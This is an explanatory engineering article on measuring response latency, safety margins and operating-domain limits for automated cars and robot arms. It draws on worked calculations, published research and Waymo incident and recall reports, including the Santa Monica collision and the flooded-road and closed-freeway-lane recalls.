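A software update can change how quickly a machine responds as well as what it does. If a developer replaces a driving model with a larger one, the car may make better decisions but take a tenth of a second longer to make each one. This increases end-to-end latency, the time from an event in the world to the start of the machine's physical response.

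A machine keeps moving during the response delay. In 100 milliseconds (ms), a car at 65 mph covers 2.9 metres, and a robot arm moving at 1 metre per second covers 10 centimetres, which is enough to knock over the glass it was reaching for.

### Where the time goes

The table breaks down the response delay of a car whose camera takes 30 images a second. The times are illustrative and do not describe any particular vehicle.

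| Part | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next image | The camera misses an event that falls just after one image until it takes the next | 17 ms on average, 33 ms at worst |
| Exposure and readout | The sensor collects light, then outputs the image | 20 ms |
| Transfer | The image travels to the computer | 10 ms |
| Perception | Software finds and tracks road users | 60 ms |
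| Planning | Software chooses a path; in many robots one model does this and perception together | 50 ms |
| Command | The instruction reaches the brake or motor controller | 5 ms |
| Actuator response | Brake pressure builds until the car starts to slow | 100 ms |

The total delay averages 262 ms, during which a car at 65 mph travels 7.6 metres. Perception and planning account for 110 ms of this, so reporting only the computing time would leave out more than half the delay.

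Engineers can time most of these parts while the machine is working. Cameras, computers and motor controllers have separate clocks. Two clocks whose rates differ by 20 parts per million are 72 ms apart after an hour, so engineers synchronise them over the machine's network. The camera marks each image with the time of capture, and the software passes that time stamp along with everything it computes from the image. When the brake controller receives a command, it can subtract the stamp from the current time and log the age of the information behind the command. If the command draws on several sensors, the software should keep the oldest stamp.

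A robot's log can leave out the start and end of the response delay. If the computer stamps an image on arrival instead of at capture, the log omits exposure, readout and transfer. The log also stops when the command arrives, before anything moves. To measure the full delay, a tester can program the robot to move when a lamp lights up, then film the lamp and the arm with an external camera at 1,000 frames a second. If the arm starts to move 180 frames after the lamp lights, the delay is 180 ms. If the robot's log shows 140 ms, it is missing 40 ms, and the developer can allow for that when reading logs from service.

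Published delay figures cover different intervals. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) defines a robot's inference delay as the time from acquiring an observation to having the resulting actions ready. This includes network delay but excludes the time taken to make the observation. Two companies' delay figures are comparable only if they cover the same steps.

### The slowest responses

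Suppose a car takes 250 ms to respond 999 times out of 1,000, and 1,250 ms the other time. Its mean response time is only 251 ms, but at 65 mph each slow response adds 29 metres to the distance covered before braking. If the car makes ten decisions a second, 36 of its 36,000 decisions each hour would be slow.

Engineers therefore report percentiles as well as the mean. The 99th percentile is the time that the slowest 1% of responses exceed, and the 99.9th percentile is the same for the slowest 0.1%. In this example the 99th percentile is still 250 ms, so a developer who checked no higher percentile would miss the problem.

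Responses may also be slowest when a delay does the most harm. Some software takes longer when there are more people to track, and a hot processor may slow itself down, so a car could be slowest on a crowded street in summer. Developers can check for this by calculating the delay percentiles separately for crowded scenes.

The delay also has to be timed across the whole system. If each of six parts has an independent 1% chance of a long pause, about 6% of responses will contain at least one, even though each part would pass a test that allowed one pause in 100 responses.

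By the rule of three, 3,000 responses within a time limit are enough to show that fewer than one in 1,000 exceed it. A car making ten decisions a second collects 3,000 responses in five minutes, but if it spends those minutes on one quiet street, the responses are so similar that they amount to closer to one independent observation than 3,000. The test therefore has to cover the range of scenes, temperatures and network conditions that the machine will meet in service. The developer can then put the limit in the safety case and use the share of responses that exceed it as a safety performance indicator.

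### Benchmarks that wait for the model

Many simulated benchmarks advance the world by one step, give the policy its images and pause until it responds. A model that needs 500 ms can therefore get the same score as one that needs 50 ms. On a real street at 30 mph, the car would travel 6 metres further before the slower model responded.

*Towards Streaming Perception*, a 2020 paper by Li, Wang and Ramanan, proposed a single score for the accuracy and delay of video object detectors. At every moment, the test compares the detector's latest finished result with the objects' current positions. If a detector takes 100 ms and a cyclist moves at 5 metres per second, the detector places the cyclist half a metre behind the true position. The detector that scored best was between the fastest and the most accurate. Software that predicted where objects would be by the time it finished could recover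 some of the score lost to delay.

Robot benchmarks can also fail to show the effects of delay because the objects in them stay still. If a robot pauses for half a second in front of a bowl, the bowl will still be in the same place. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, created 12 simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing, in which the robot cannot hold its position while it computes. They added delays of up to four control steps and ran 2,048 attempts for each setting.

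### Robot policies that plan while moving

Vision-language-action models are slow compared with the robots they control. These are some published times:

| Model | What the time covers | Time | Distance at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Reading the images and instruction, before computing any actions | 46 ms | 5 cm |
| π0.5 | Computing one set of actions | 76 ms | 8 cm |
| Model in *Learning Native Continuation* | One pass through the model, without speed optimisations | 170 ms | 17 cm |
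| OpenVLA, optimised for speed | Best reported latency on an NVIDIA A100 processor | 321 ms | 32 cm |

The third figure comes from *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026), and the others come from the paper by Black and colleagues. The models ran on different hardware, so the table does not show which design is fastest.

A robot running π0 needs a new command every 20 ms, so the model cannot compute commands one at a time. It produces a sequence of future actions, called a chunk, and the robot carries out part of it before the model receives a new observation. In experiments by Black and colleagues, each π0.5 chunk contained one second of actions. Under the standard method, the robot carried out the first half-second, then stopped while the model computed the next chunk.

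Inference is only a small part of this robot's reaction time. The model takes 76 ms and the network about 15 ms of each cycle, which lasts about 591 ms. If something moves just after the robot has taken its images, the robot finishes the cycle, takes new images and computes for another 91 ms before it can respond. The total delay is 682 ms, nine times the inference time, and an arm moving at 1 metre per second would travel half a metre in the meantime. Camera and motor delays add to this.

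A robot can avoid the pauses by computing its next chunk of actions while it carries out the current one, but the two plans may conflict. The old plan might take the arm over an obstacle and the new one under it, so switching would make the arm jerk. Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, fixes the actions the robot will carry out while the model computes, and generates the rest to follow on from them. The old plan's influence then fades over the next few actions. To decide how many actions to fix, the method assumes the next delay will be as long as the longest recent one. Using the average delay instead would leave the robot without a plan whenever the model took longer than usual.

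Black and colleagues tested this on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and making a bed. They also ran tests with 100 ms or 200 ms of added delay to imitate a larger model or a distant computer. They tried each method ten times per task at each delay where it could run, for a total of 480 attempts and 28 hours of robot time.

The researchers measured throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time taken. Real-time chunking had the highest throughput at every delay, significantly so at the two longer ones, and did not slow down as the delay grew. Throughput under the standard method fell steadily, partly because 200 ms of extra delay raises the share of time the robot stands still from 15% to 37%. However, real-time chunking also finished tasks sooner when the researchers excluded the pauses, which suggests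 that the pauses cause mistakes as well. A third method, averaging overlapping plans, shook the robot so much with 100 ms of added delay that it triggered the robot's protective stop.

The method's own developers produced these results, and ten attempts per task are too few to measure the success rate on any one task. The tasks also involved objects that mostly stay put until the robot touches them. With 200 ms added, the robot acted on images at least 0.3 seconds old, and real-time chunking does not reduce that age. The experiment shows that a robot can move smoothly despite a long delay, but not that it would react in time to a hand reaching into its path. *FutureRTC* (2026) addresses this delay between capturing an image and acting on it, which is likely to grow as models get larger and more of them run on remote computers.

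Experiments also tend to use steadier delays than a customer's robot would have. In *Learning Native Continuation*, the delay on fixed hardware usually varied by no more than one control step, and the researchers made it constant at 267 ms by adding idle time whenever the model finished early. This allows a fair comparison between policies, but delays on a warehouse network will vary more, and the paper recommends adapting to recorded delays in real deployments.

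### How quickly human drivers respond

A common way to judge an automated driver's delay is to compare it with a human driver's. Older research treated response time as a property of the driver. Marc Green's widely cited estimates from 2000 were about 0.7 seconds for an expected event, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected one and 1.5 seconds for a sudden intrusion.

Waymo researchers Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, give two reasons why fixed response times don't work in traffic. First, people respond faster when a situation is more urgent. In experiments where the car in front braked, average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap between the cars explained 88% of the variance between studies. Second, it is often unclear when to start timing the response. A car approaching on a side road may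 be visible for several seconds before a driver has any reason to think it will not give way.

Engström and colleagues' model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Response time starts when events stop matching what the driver expected. Evidence then builds up until it reaches a threshold, and the driver acts. A low threshold gives fast responses but makes the driver brake for harmless events, while a high one delays the response. They fitted a simple version to real rear-end crashes and near-crashes. People marked the start of the surprise in each recording according to set rules, so the measured response time depends partly on those rules.

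A newer model divides a human response into parts, much as engineers do for a machine. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) simulated a driver 1.5 seconds behind a car that braked hard. The modelled driver took 1.4 seconds to respond: 0.6 to perceive the braking, 0.6 to abandon the current plan and 0.2 to switch pedals.

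People can take much longer to respond when they do not know what will happen next. When an oncoming car swerved towards their lane in a driving simulator, participants typically took 3.5 to 4.5 seconds to brake or steer. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes a pattern of stimulus, wait and response in such events. Waiting can be sensible, because the other car may return to its lane, and a driver who swerves at once may move into its path. An automated car that responds in 0.3 seconds therefore does not necessarily drive better in this situation.

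Waymo (2026) now uses the newer model, which it calls ReD, as a benchmark for a careful and competent driver. Unlike NIEON, ReD can represent a driver who anticipates a risk before a conflict begins. But Schumann and colleagues adjusted it to match how people behaved in experiments, and most of those people crashed in one version of the oncoming-car test, so a model that matches them does not necessarily match careful drivers. The three conflicts they tested involved only vehicles, not pedestrians.

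The UN regulation on automated lane keeping contains two models of a "competent and careful" driver to help decide which collisions a person could have prevented. In the first, when another car cuts in, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 near-crashes recorded in ordinary cars, replacing the real driver's evasive action with the model's response.

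The first model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three of the 38 events. The second braked much earlier than the drivers did. A regulator using the first model might excuse an automated car for a collision that ordinary drivers avoid, and one using the second might blame it for a collision that few drivers could prevent. The test favours the human drivers, because they avoided a crash in all 38 events, but the effect is probably small, since only three of the 685 events the researchers started with were crashes.

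### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving north at 17 mph near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane. She crossed quickly in front of that car, behind a large SUV, and entered the path of the Waymo car, which hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

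Waymo reports in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If it braked at a steady 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, it needed about 3.6 metres to do that. At 17 mph, a car covers 3.8 metres in half a second, so with an extra delay of half a second or more, it would have reached her before it began to brake and hit her with about eight times the energy.

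Waymo also claims that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. With the same braking, that driver would have started to brake about 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo car did. The claim does not seem to understate human reflexes. A person who took Green's 1.5 seconds to respond would not have braked before impact, unless the car itself took more than a second to respond. The claim also fits Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes in Arizona, in which, according to the trade site The Robot Report, NIEON would have cut the risk of serious injury by 84% and Waymo's software by 93%. But Waymo's post does not give the car's response time or show how the company arrived at 14 mph.

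The main objection is that a careful driver would have expected children to appear between cars at school drop-off and slowed down before the girl was visible. Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that Waymo's comparison appears to use a model like NIEON, which covers only what happens once the hazard is visible. Koopman also told Axios in *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

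A calculation supports this objection. With the same response time and braking, the Waymo car would have stopped before reaching the girl from any speed below about 16 mph. It had left a zone with a 15 mph limit about 40 feet before the impact, and at 15 mph it would not have hit her. A person who braked 0.3 seconds later would have needed to be driving at about 12 or 13 mph to stop in time. Waymo may therefore be right that a human driver at 17 mph would have hit the girl harder, but a slower human driver might not have hit her at all.

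Whether a careful driver would have gone that slowly depends on what was visible on the street. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release its video. NHTSA (2026) describes a double-parked SUV, a crossing guard and other children, but the NTSB, relying on video, says the SUV was in a queue at a stop sign.

NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January to find out whether the car showed appropriate caution near the school. It also planned to examine the car's behaviour in school zones, its compliance with speed limits and its response after the impact. KQED reported, citing federal records, that this was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child. In early September 2026, the NTSB said it was still investigating all aspects of the crash and had not determined a probable cause.

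### Remote assistance and teleoperation

A distant human adds delays of a different kind, whether that person advises the machine or controls it directly.

A tester can measure the video delay by placing a running clock in front of the machine's camera and photographing the clock and the operator's screen together. The difference between the two readings is the delay. Time stamps on the commands show how long they take to reach the machine. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, the operator takes 1.4 seconds to respond and the command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the car, the total is 1.7 seconds, during which a car at 17 mph travels 13 metres. In Santa Monica, the car braked for only about 0.7 seconds before the impact, so no remote operator could have helped.

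With remote assistance, the wait for an answer can be much longer than the communication delay. Suppose a power cut knocks out a city's traffic lights and 100 cars ask for help at once. If ten assistants each take 30 seconds per car, the last car gets its answer after five minutes. Operators should therefore measure the time from request to answer, including the slowest cases during surges in demand.

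Published figures cover only parts of the response delay. Black and colleagues give 10 to 20 ms for a local network between a robot and the computer running its model, with no person involved. The NTSB reports that after the Santa Monica collision, Waymo's remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, but it gives no delays. A signal takes only about 16 ms to travel the 3,200 km from Michigan to Santa Monica through optical fibre, so most of the delay on such a link probably comes from video processing, the mobile network and the assistant's response time.

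Remote links also fail. Under the industry's definition of Level 4 automation, which Waymo claims for its cars, the vehicle must handle failures and stop safely without human help. Remote advice suits decisions that can wait, such as whether Cruise's car should have moved after its collision. The car must also cope with bad advice, as a remote assistant's wrong answer at a school bus in Austin showed.

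Teleoperated robots depend on the link to their operator for every movement, so they need a rule for stopping when commands arrive late. If a robot is set to stop once its latest command is 200 ms old, an arm moving at 1 metre per second will travel 20 cm before it begins to brake. A tester can check this by cutting the link while the arm is moving and measuring how far it goes.

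## How safety margins and operating limits are measured in use

A machine's safety margin is the distance or time it keeps from people and objects. A robot arm that travels 20 cm before it starts to brake is harmless if the nearest person is two metres away, but may injure someone 10 cm away.

Leaving the operational design domain (ODD) is separate from losing the safety margin, and either can happen without the other. A robotaxi that tailgates a lorry on a dry city street has lost its margin but is still inside its ODD. A robotaxi that drives down an empty freeway lane closed for roadworks has left its ODD even though nothing is near it, so a developer who logs only distances would miss the departure.

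### Time to collision and post-encroachment time

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind a van travelling at 5 metres per second, has a TTC of two seconds. The calculation assumes that both vehicles keep their speed and direction.

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. If a pedestrian steps out of a car's path and the car crosses that spot 1.2 seconds later, the PET is 1.2 seconds. Measuring PET requires no assumption about what either road user will do next, but it can be measured only after the second one reaches the spot, so a car can't use it to decide when to brake.

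Time to collision (TTC) and post-encroachment time (PET) both miss some dangerous situations. A car following five metres behind a lorry at the same 25 metres per second has no TTC, because the gap isn't closing. If the lorry brakes hard, the car must start braking equally hard within 0.2 seconds to avoid hitting it. A car that brakes violently, stops a metre short of a cyclist and waits four seconds before moving on has a PET of over four seconds, the same as a car that stopped gently and waited as long.

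### A minimum following distance

Researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. One of them gives the distance at which a following car can avoid a collision even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car's response time is ρ, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while b_max is the hardest the front car could brake. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last term is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

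Take a rear car at 25 metres per second (56 mph) and a front car at 20 (45 mph), with a = 2, b_min = 5 and b_max = 8, all in metres per second squared. With a response time of 0.25 seconds, d is

6.25 + 0.06 + 65.03 − 25 ≈ 46 metres

With a response time of 0.75 seconds, the distance is about 65 metres. The extra half-second adds 12.5 metres of travel at the original speed, and the assumption that the car might be accelerating in the meantime adds about 6 more.

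The assumed braking matters even more. If the rear car were also assumed to brake at 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance at the shorter response time would fall from 46 metres to 22. A company could therefore halve the required distance and log far fewer violations by changing b_min in its software, without changing how its cars drive. Anyone comparing violation counts needs to fix the parameters first and check b_min against the worst tyres and wettest roads in the ODD.

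### Logging violations and sorting them by cause

The car's computer can calculate d several times a second and compare it with the actual gap. When the gap is shorter than d, the software logs how long the violation lasted, how far the gap fell below d, and the sensor data from the preceding seconds. It should count a continuous violation as one episode, because at ten readings a second, a four-second violation would otherwise be counted as 40 violations.

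Many violations begin when another driver cuts in, which the robotaxi can't prevent. RSS requires the robotaxi to respond by braking at b_min or harder, once its response time has passed, until it has restored the distance. In a hypothetical log of 1,000 episodes, 900 began with another driver cutting in. If the robotaxi responded properly to 885 of those and closed the gap itself in the other 100 episodes, the developer has 115 to investigate. Counting all 1,000 would mostly measure how other people drive, and counting only the 100 would leave out 15 bad responses.

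Sorting violations by cause still takes judgement. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason, the driver behind may swerve around it and cut in, and a rule that assigns the violation to whoever moved last would blame that driver. The log also leaves out any violation involving a road user that the software failed to detect.

### How far a robot must stay from a person

For a robot arm that works near people without a fence, one recognised method is speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone can reach it. The minimum gap is the protective separation distance:

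S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The values below are for a made-up arm moving at 1 metre per second.

| Term | Meaning | Example value | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_h (T_r + T_s) | How far the person walks while the robot reacts (T_r) and stops (T_s) | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
| v_r T_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to slow | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
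| S_s | How far it moves while stopping | Steady braking for 0.3 s | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | | 0.20 m |
| Z_d + Z_r | Possible error in the positions of the person and the robot | 0.05 + 0.01 m | 0.06 m |
| S | Total | | 1.15 m |

More than half the distance allows for the person's movement. The usual assumption for walking speed is 1.6 metres per second, and a person running at 3 metres per second would need another 0.56 metres. If the arm slows to half speed as someone approaches, and so stops in half the time, the distance shrinks to about 0.75 metres. The robot can then keep working slowly with a person nearby.

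The formula's accuracy depends on the stopping time and distance, which a tester must measure on the installed robot. The tester fits the heaviest load, runs the arm outstretched at its highest permitted speed and triggers the stop by breaking into the monitored area. Sensors then record the time and distance until the arm is still. A common rule in machine safety is to repeat the stop at least ten times and use the longest time or the average plus three standard deviations, whichever is greater. If ten stops average 0.37 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the longest takes 0.39, the tester uses 0.40.

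The tester has to repeat the measurement because brakes wear, and ordinary service records may not show the wear. In a routine protective stop, the motors often slow the arm and the brakes only hold it afterwards, so the logs could look normal for years while the brakes deteriorate, until the power fails and the brakes have to stop the arm alone. Testers check for wear by cutting the power with the arm in a standard position and carrying a standard load. Many robots can also test themselves by closing a brake and pushing against it with the motor to see whether the joint slips. If wear lengthened the example arm's stopping time to 0.4 seconds and its stopping distance to 0.2 metres, the separation distance would rise from 1.15 to 1.36 metres. The owner would then have to enlarge the monitored area, slow the arm or replace the brakes.

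### ISO 10218 and robots that walk or roll

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition, the first since 2011, has one part for robot manufacturers and another for the companies that install robots. It incorporates ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that contained the separation formula and limits on how hard a robot may press against or strike a person. It also states explicitly which safety functions a robot needs and how reliable they must be, and adds cybersecurity requirements. Manufacturers must still supply stopping data, and installers must validate the finished installation.

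The 2025 edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because safety depends on the whole installation. For example, the same arm can be safe near people when fitted with a foam gripper and dangerous when fitted with a knife.

These methods work best for an arm bolted to the floor. A mobile base adds its own speed to the arm's, and its stopping distance depends on the floor. A base travelling at 1.5 metres per second needs 0.56 metres to stop if it can brake at 2 metres per second squared, but 1.1 metres if a wet floor halves its grip. A stopping test on a dry factory floor would not reveal the longer distance.

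Legged robots are harder to stop safely, because cutting the power makes them fall over. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall can hit someone about 1.7 metres from its feet as it falls, well outside the 1.15 metres calculated for the example arm. If it stays powered and takes a few steps to regain its balance, it hasn't stopped yet. An ISO committee has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must actively keep their balance. Until such a standard is in force, developers have no agreed definition of a safe stop for these machines, and so no agreed way to test one.

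### Waymo's flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather-based controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and in places where flooding was more likely. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 driving systems. The company was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report.

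The car detected the water, but its software did not make it stop. The interim remedy worked around this by keeping cars away from places that might flood, which required knowing about a flood before a car got there. In May, a storm in Atlanta arrived too quickly for this to work.

AJC (2026) reports that one car needed recovery and that the storm temporarily held up "a handful" of others. One of its videographers was in a Waymo car that got stuck three times. The car first tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park, and an agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. It then got stuck under a bridge in the lane with more water, while cars in the other lane got through more easily. Waymo said the flooding began before the National Weather Service issued an advisory. The company's own triggers did not react in time either,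 according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

A weather alert is a substitute measure for water on the road, and a developer can test how good a substitute it is by comparing past alerts with past floods. If a city's roads flood for 20 hours a year, and alerts cover 18 of those hours but last 200 hours in total, pausing service during every alert would stop it for 200 hours and still leave two hours in which cars may meet floodwater. Lowering the trigger would cover more floods but stop service for longer. Weather data would not reveal flooding from a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer AJC's question about how a car would respond to one.

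### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones covered 3,871 driving systems. In Phoenix in April, its cars drove past signs closing ramps that led to planned roadworks. In the San Francisco Bay Area in May, they drove between the cones into closed lanes. The amended recall report, published by NHTSA, attributes the failures to software that did not recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

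As with the floods, the interim remedy restricted where the cars drove, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The permanent remedy improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might already be in one, and Waymo made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered. These last two changes are useful because they address cases where recognition fails.

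On 30 July, Waymo announced that passenger freeway rides would return, starting in Phoenix (SFist, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, 2026). The cars then entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). There were no collisions or injuries. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo filed it on 19 November without a finished remedy (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

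The earlier recall listed 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the new one lists 11 in 40 days. The similar counts do not show that the software remedy had no effect, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period, its fleet was larger by the autumn, and the two recalls may define an entry differently. To judge the remedy, an outsider would need to know how many closures the cars encountered in each period.

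California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's robotaxis from freeways without waiting for that figure. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the agency also cited a car that tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles as they slowed traffic on Interstate 280. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

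The other recall that Waymo filed on 19 November concerned a limit that the car had recognised. A car was obeying a police officer's directions at an intersection when something blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. An officer's signal still applies when the car cannot see the officer, so the software has to retain the instruction. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November.

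### Counting exits from the ODD

Before counting exits, a developer has to decide which boundary to use. In California, the DMV approves the ODD of each driverless service. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* reports that on 21 November 2025 the DMV approved an expansion that included San Diego and Sacramento. A company can also set narrower limits, as Waymo did after the flood. A car on a road that Waymo had temporarily closed to its fleet would be outside the company's limits but still inside the approved ODD.

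Some operating limits come from outside the company and change from hour to hour. According to a California DMV rulemaking document, the state's rules require a company to direct its driverless cars to leave or avoid an area when an emergency official tells it to. The company can measure how long the last car took to leave.

A car cannot count the exits that it fails to detect. A developer therefore needs a second source, such as road agencies' closure records, flood reports or calls from the police, to compare with the cars' own logs. Two sources can also show roughly how many exits both missed. If the cars flagged 28 entries into closed lanes, the agencies' records reveal 30, and 21 appear in both, then the cars caught 21 of the agencies' 30, or 70%. If they caught the same share of all entries, the total is about

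28 × 30 / 21 = 40

The two sources together found 37 entries, so about three went unnoticed. This method of estimation, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes that the two sources miss entries independently. Both could easily miss an unannounced closure on an unlit road, and the true total would then be higher.

A minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over, is easier to count because the car's own system starts it, but the count is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose two fleets each leave their ODD 60 times. One detects 50 of the exits and the other only 20, and each responds to every exit it detects with a manoeuvre. The second fleet looks less eventful in the records, although its cars kept driving after 40 exits. BMW's engineers treated every manoeuvre as worth analysing, which makes sense if they also look for manoeuvres that should have happened but didn't.

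The log also needs to record where the car stopped and how long it stayed there. The Atlanta car tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded car park. A simple count of such manoeuvres would have included this one without showing that it made the situation worse.

Developers can also measure where the edge of the ODD should be. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Weiss and Trapp, 2025) describes a monitor that groups driving images by measurable conditions, such as weather, street type, time of day and image contrast. For each group, it calculates the perception software's error rate and adds a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. A 2% error rate gives an upper limit of about 2.9% with 1,000 images and 5.9% with 50. A rare condition therefore stays outside the trusted set until the developer has collected enough data. While the car is driving,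 the monitor warns when current conditions resemble a group with a high error rate.

On recorded driving data, the monitor improved safety more than existing monitors did without making the system less available. However, it can recognise only conditions that somebody has chosen to measure. Unless water depth is one of them, the monitor would not distinguish a flooded road from any other road in clear weather.

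### Whether near misses predict crashes

Engineers count near misses because crashes are too rare to show quickly whether a change has helped. A surrogate measure such as time-to-collision (TTC) or post-encroachment time (PET) is useful for this only if a fleet with fewer near misses also has fewer crashes.

Research on human drivers provides some evidence that near-crashes are linked to crashes. The 100-Car Study, which recorded people driving ordinary cars around Washington, DC, for about a year in the early 2000s, found 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes, or about 11 near-crashes per crash. Drivers who had more near-crashes also tended to have more crashes. But most of the crashes were minor, so the study provides little evidence about deaths, and the ratio may differ for software.

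The ratio of near misses to crashes might differ between software and human drivers because they crash for different reasons. A near miss on camera usually shows someone noticing a danger late and avoiding it. The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian because its software misclassified the impact, and counting ordinary close calls would not have measured how likely that error was. Near misses should predict crashes best when both have the same cause and differ only in how late the response came.

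An operator as large as Waymo could test on its own fleet whether near misses predict injury crashes. At four million miles a week and its recent injury-crash rate, Waymo would expect about 70 such crashes in six months. It could use near misses from the previous six months to predict how those crashes would divide among cities and types of conflict, publish the prediction, and compare it with the result. A good match would justify using near misses to judge new releases, at least for common kinds of injury.

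### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory estimates the size or frequency of events more extreme than any in the data. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. For pedestrian crossings, the data are post-encroachment times (PET), where PET is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. A PET of zero means a collision, and the theory estimates how often that would happen from how often PET comes close to zero.

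The developer chooses a threshold u, takes the k encounters with a PET below it, and fits a curve to how quickly encounters become rarer as they get closer. The expected number of crashes in the same period is then about

k × (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ is the scale of the curve and ξ its shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes k × e^(−u/σ). If a fleet records 400 encounters below 1.5 seconds and the fit gives σ = 0.3 seconds, the result depends heavily on the shape:

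| Shape ξ | Expected crashes |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 |

With ξ at −0.2, the curve reaches zero exactly at the point of collision, so the predicted chance of a crash is zero. Four hundred encounters determine ξ only to within about ±0.1. Errors in σ partly offset errors in ξ, and the 95% interval around 2.7 runs from about 1 to 6.5. An interval this wide is useful for an event the fleet may not have had yet, but it can't show that one release is 20% safer than another.

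The threshold can matter even more. Suppose the same fleet had 4,900 encounters below three seconds, and a fit to all of them gave σ = 0.6 and ξ = 0. That curve correctly predicts about 400 encounters below 1.5 seconds, but it also predicts 33 crashes, 12 times as many as before. Most encounters between 1.5 and three seconds are people passing each other safely in ordinary traffic, and these encounters largely determine the fitted curve. The usual safeguard is to repeat the calculation with several thresholds and trust the result only in a range where it barely changes.

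In 2006 the traffic researchers Songchitruksa and Tarko applied this approach to right-angle collisions at signalised intersections in Indiana. Their estimates from filmed traffic broadly matched the intersections' crash records, but their simulations suggested that a reasonably precise estimate would need several weeks of observation.

The choice of threshold also affects simple counts. Suppose release A has 100 encounters below two seconds and 10 below one second, while release B has 140 and 5. A looks better at the two-second threshold and B at the one-second threshold, so a developer who sees these figures before picking a threshold can make either release look better. Setting the threshold beforehand prevents this, but a team may then tune the car to pass at 2.1 seconds instead of 1.9, which improves the score and hardly changes the risk.

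### How a cautious system can score well and cause harm

A car that often brakes needlessly may never come close to anything in front of it, but the driver behind has to react each time. In the IIHS study, other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind much more often than Waymo's cars hit others from behind. This doesn't show that Waymo's cars braked needlessly, since people also run into cautious human drivers. To measure needless braking, the developer has to log the time to collision (TTC) of the vehicle behind as well as the car's own, and count how often the car brakes hard with nothing in its path.

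A stopped car keeps an excellent margin by these measures, but it can block an ambulance or leave a passenger in a live lane. SFist reports that disabled Waymo cars probably contributed to heavy congestion in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, and CBS News mentions cars that shut down there during a power cut. Neither event would look alarming in a log of following distances. Developers can measure this harm by how long each car blocks a lane and how many other road users it delays, counting emergency vehicles separately.

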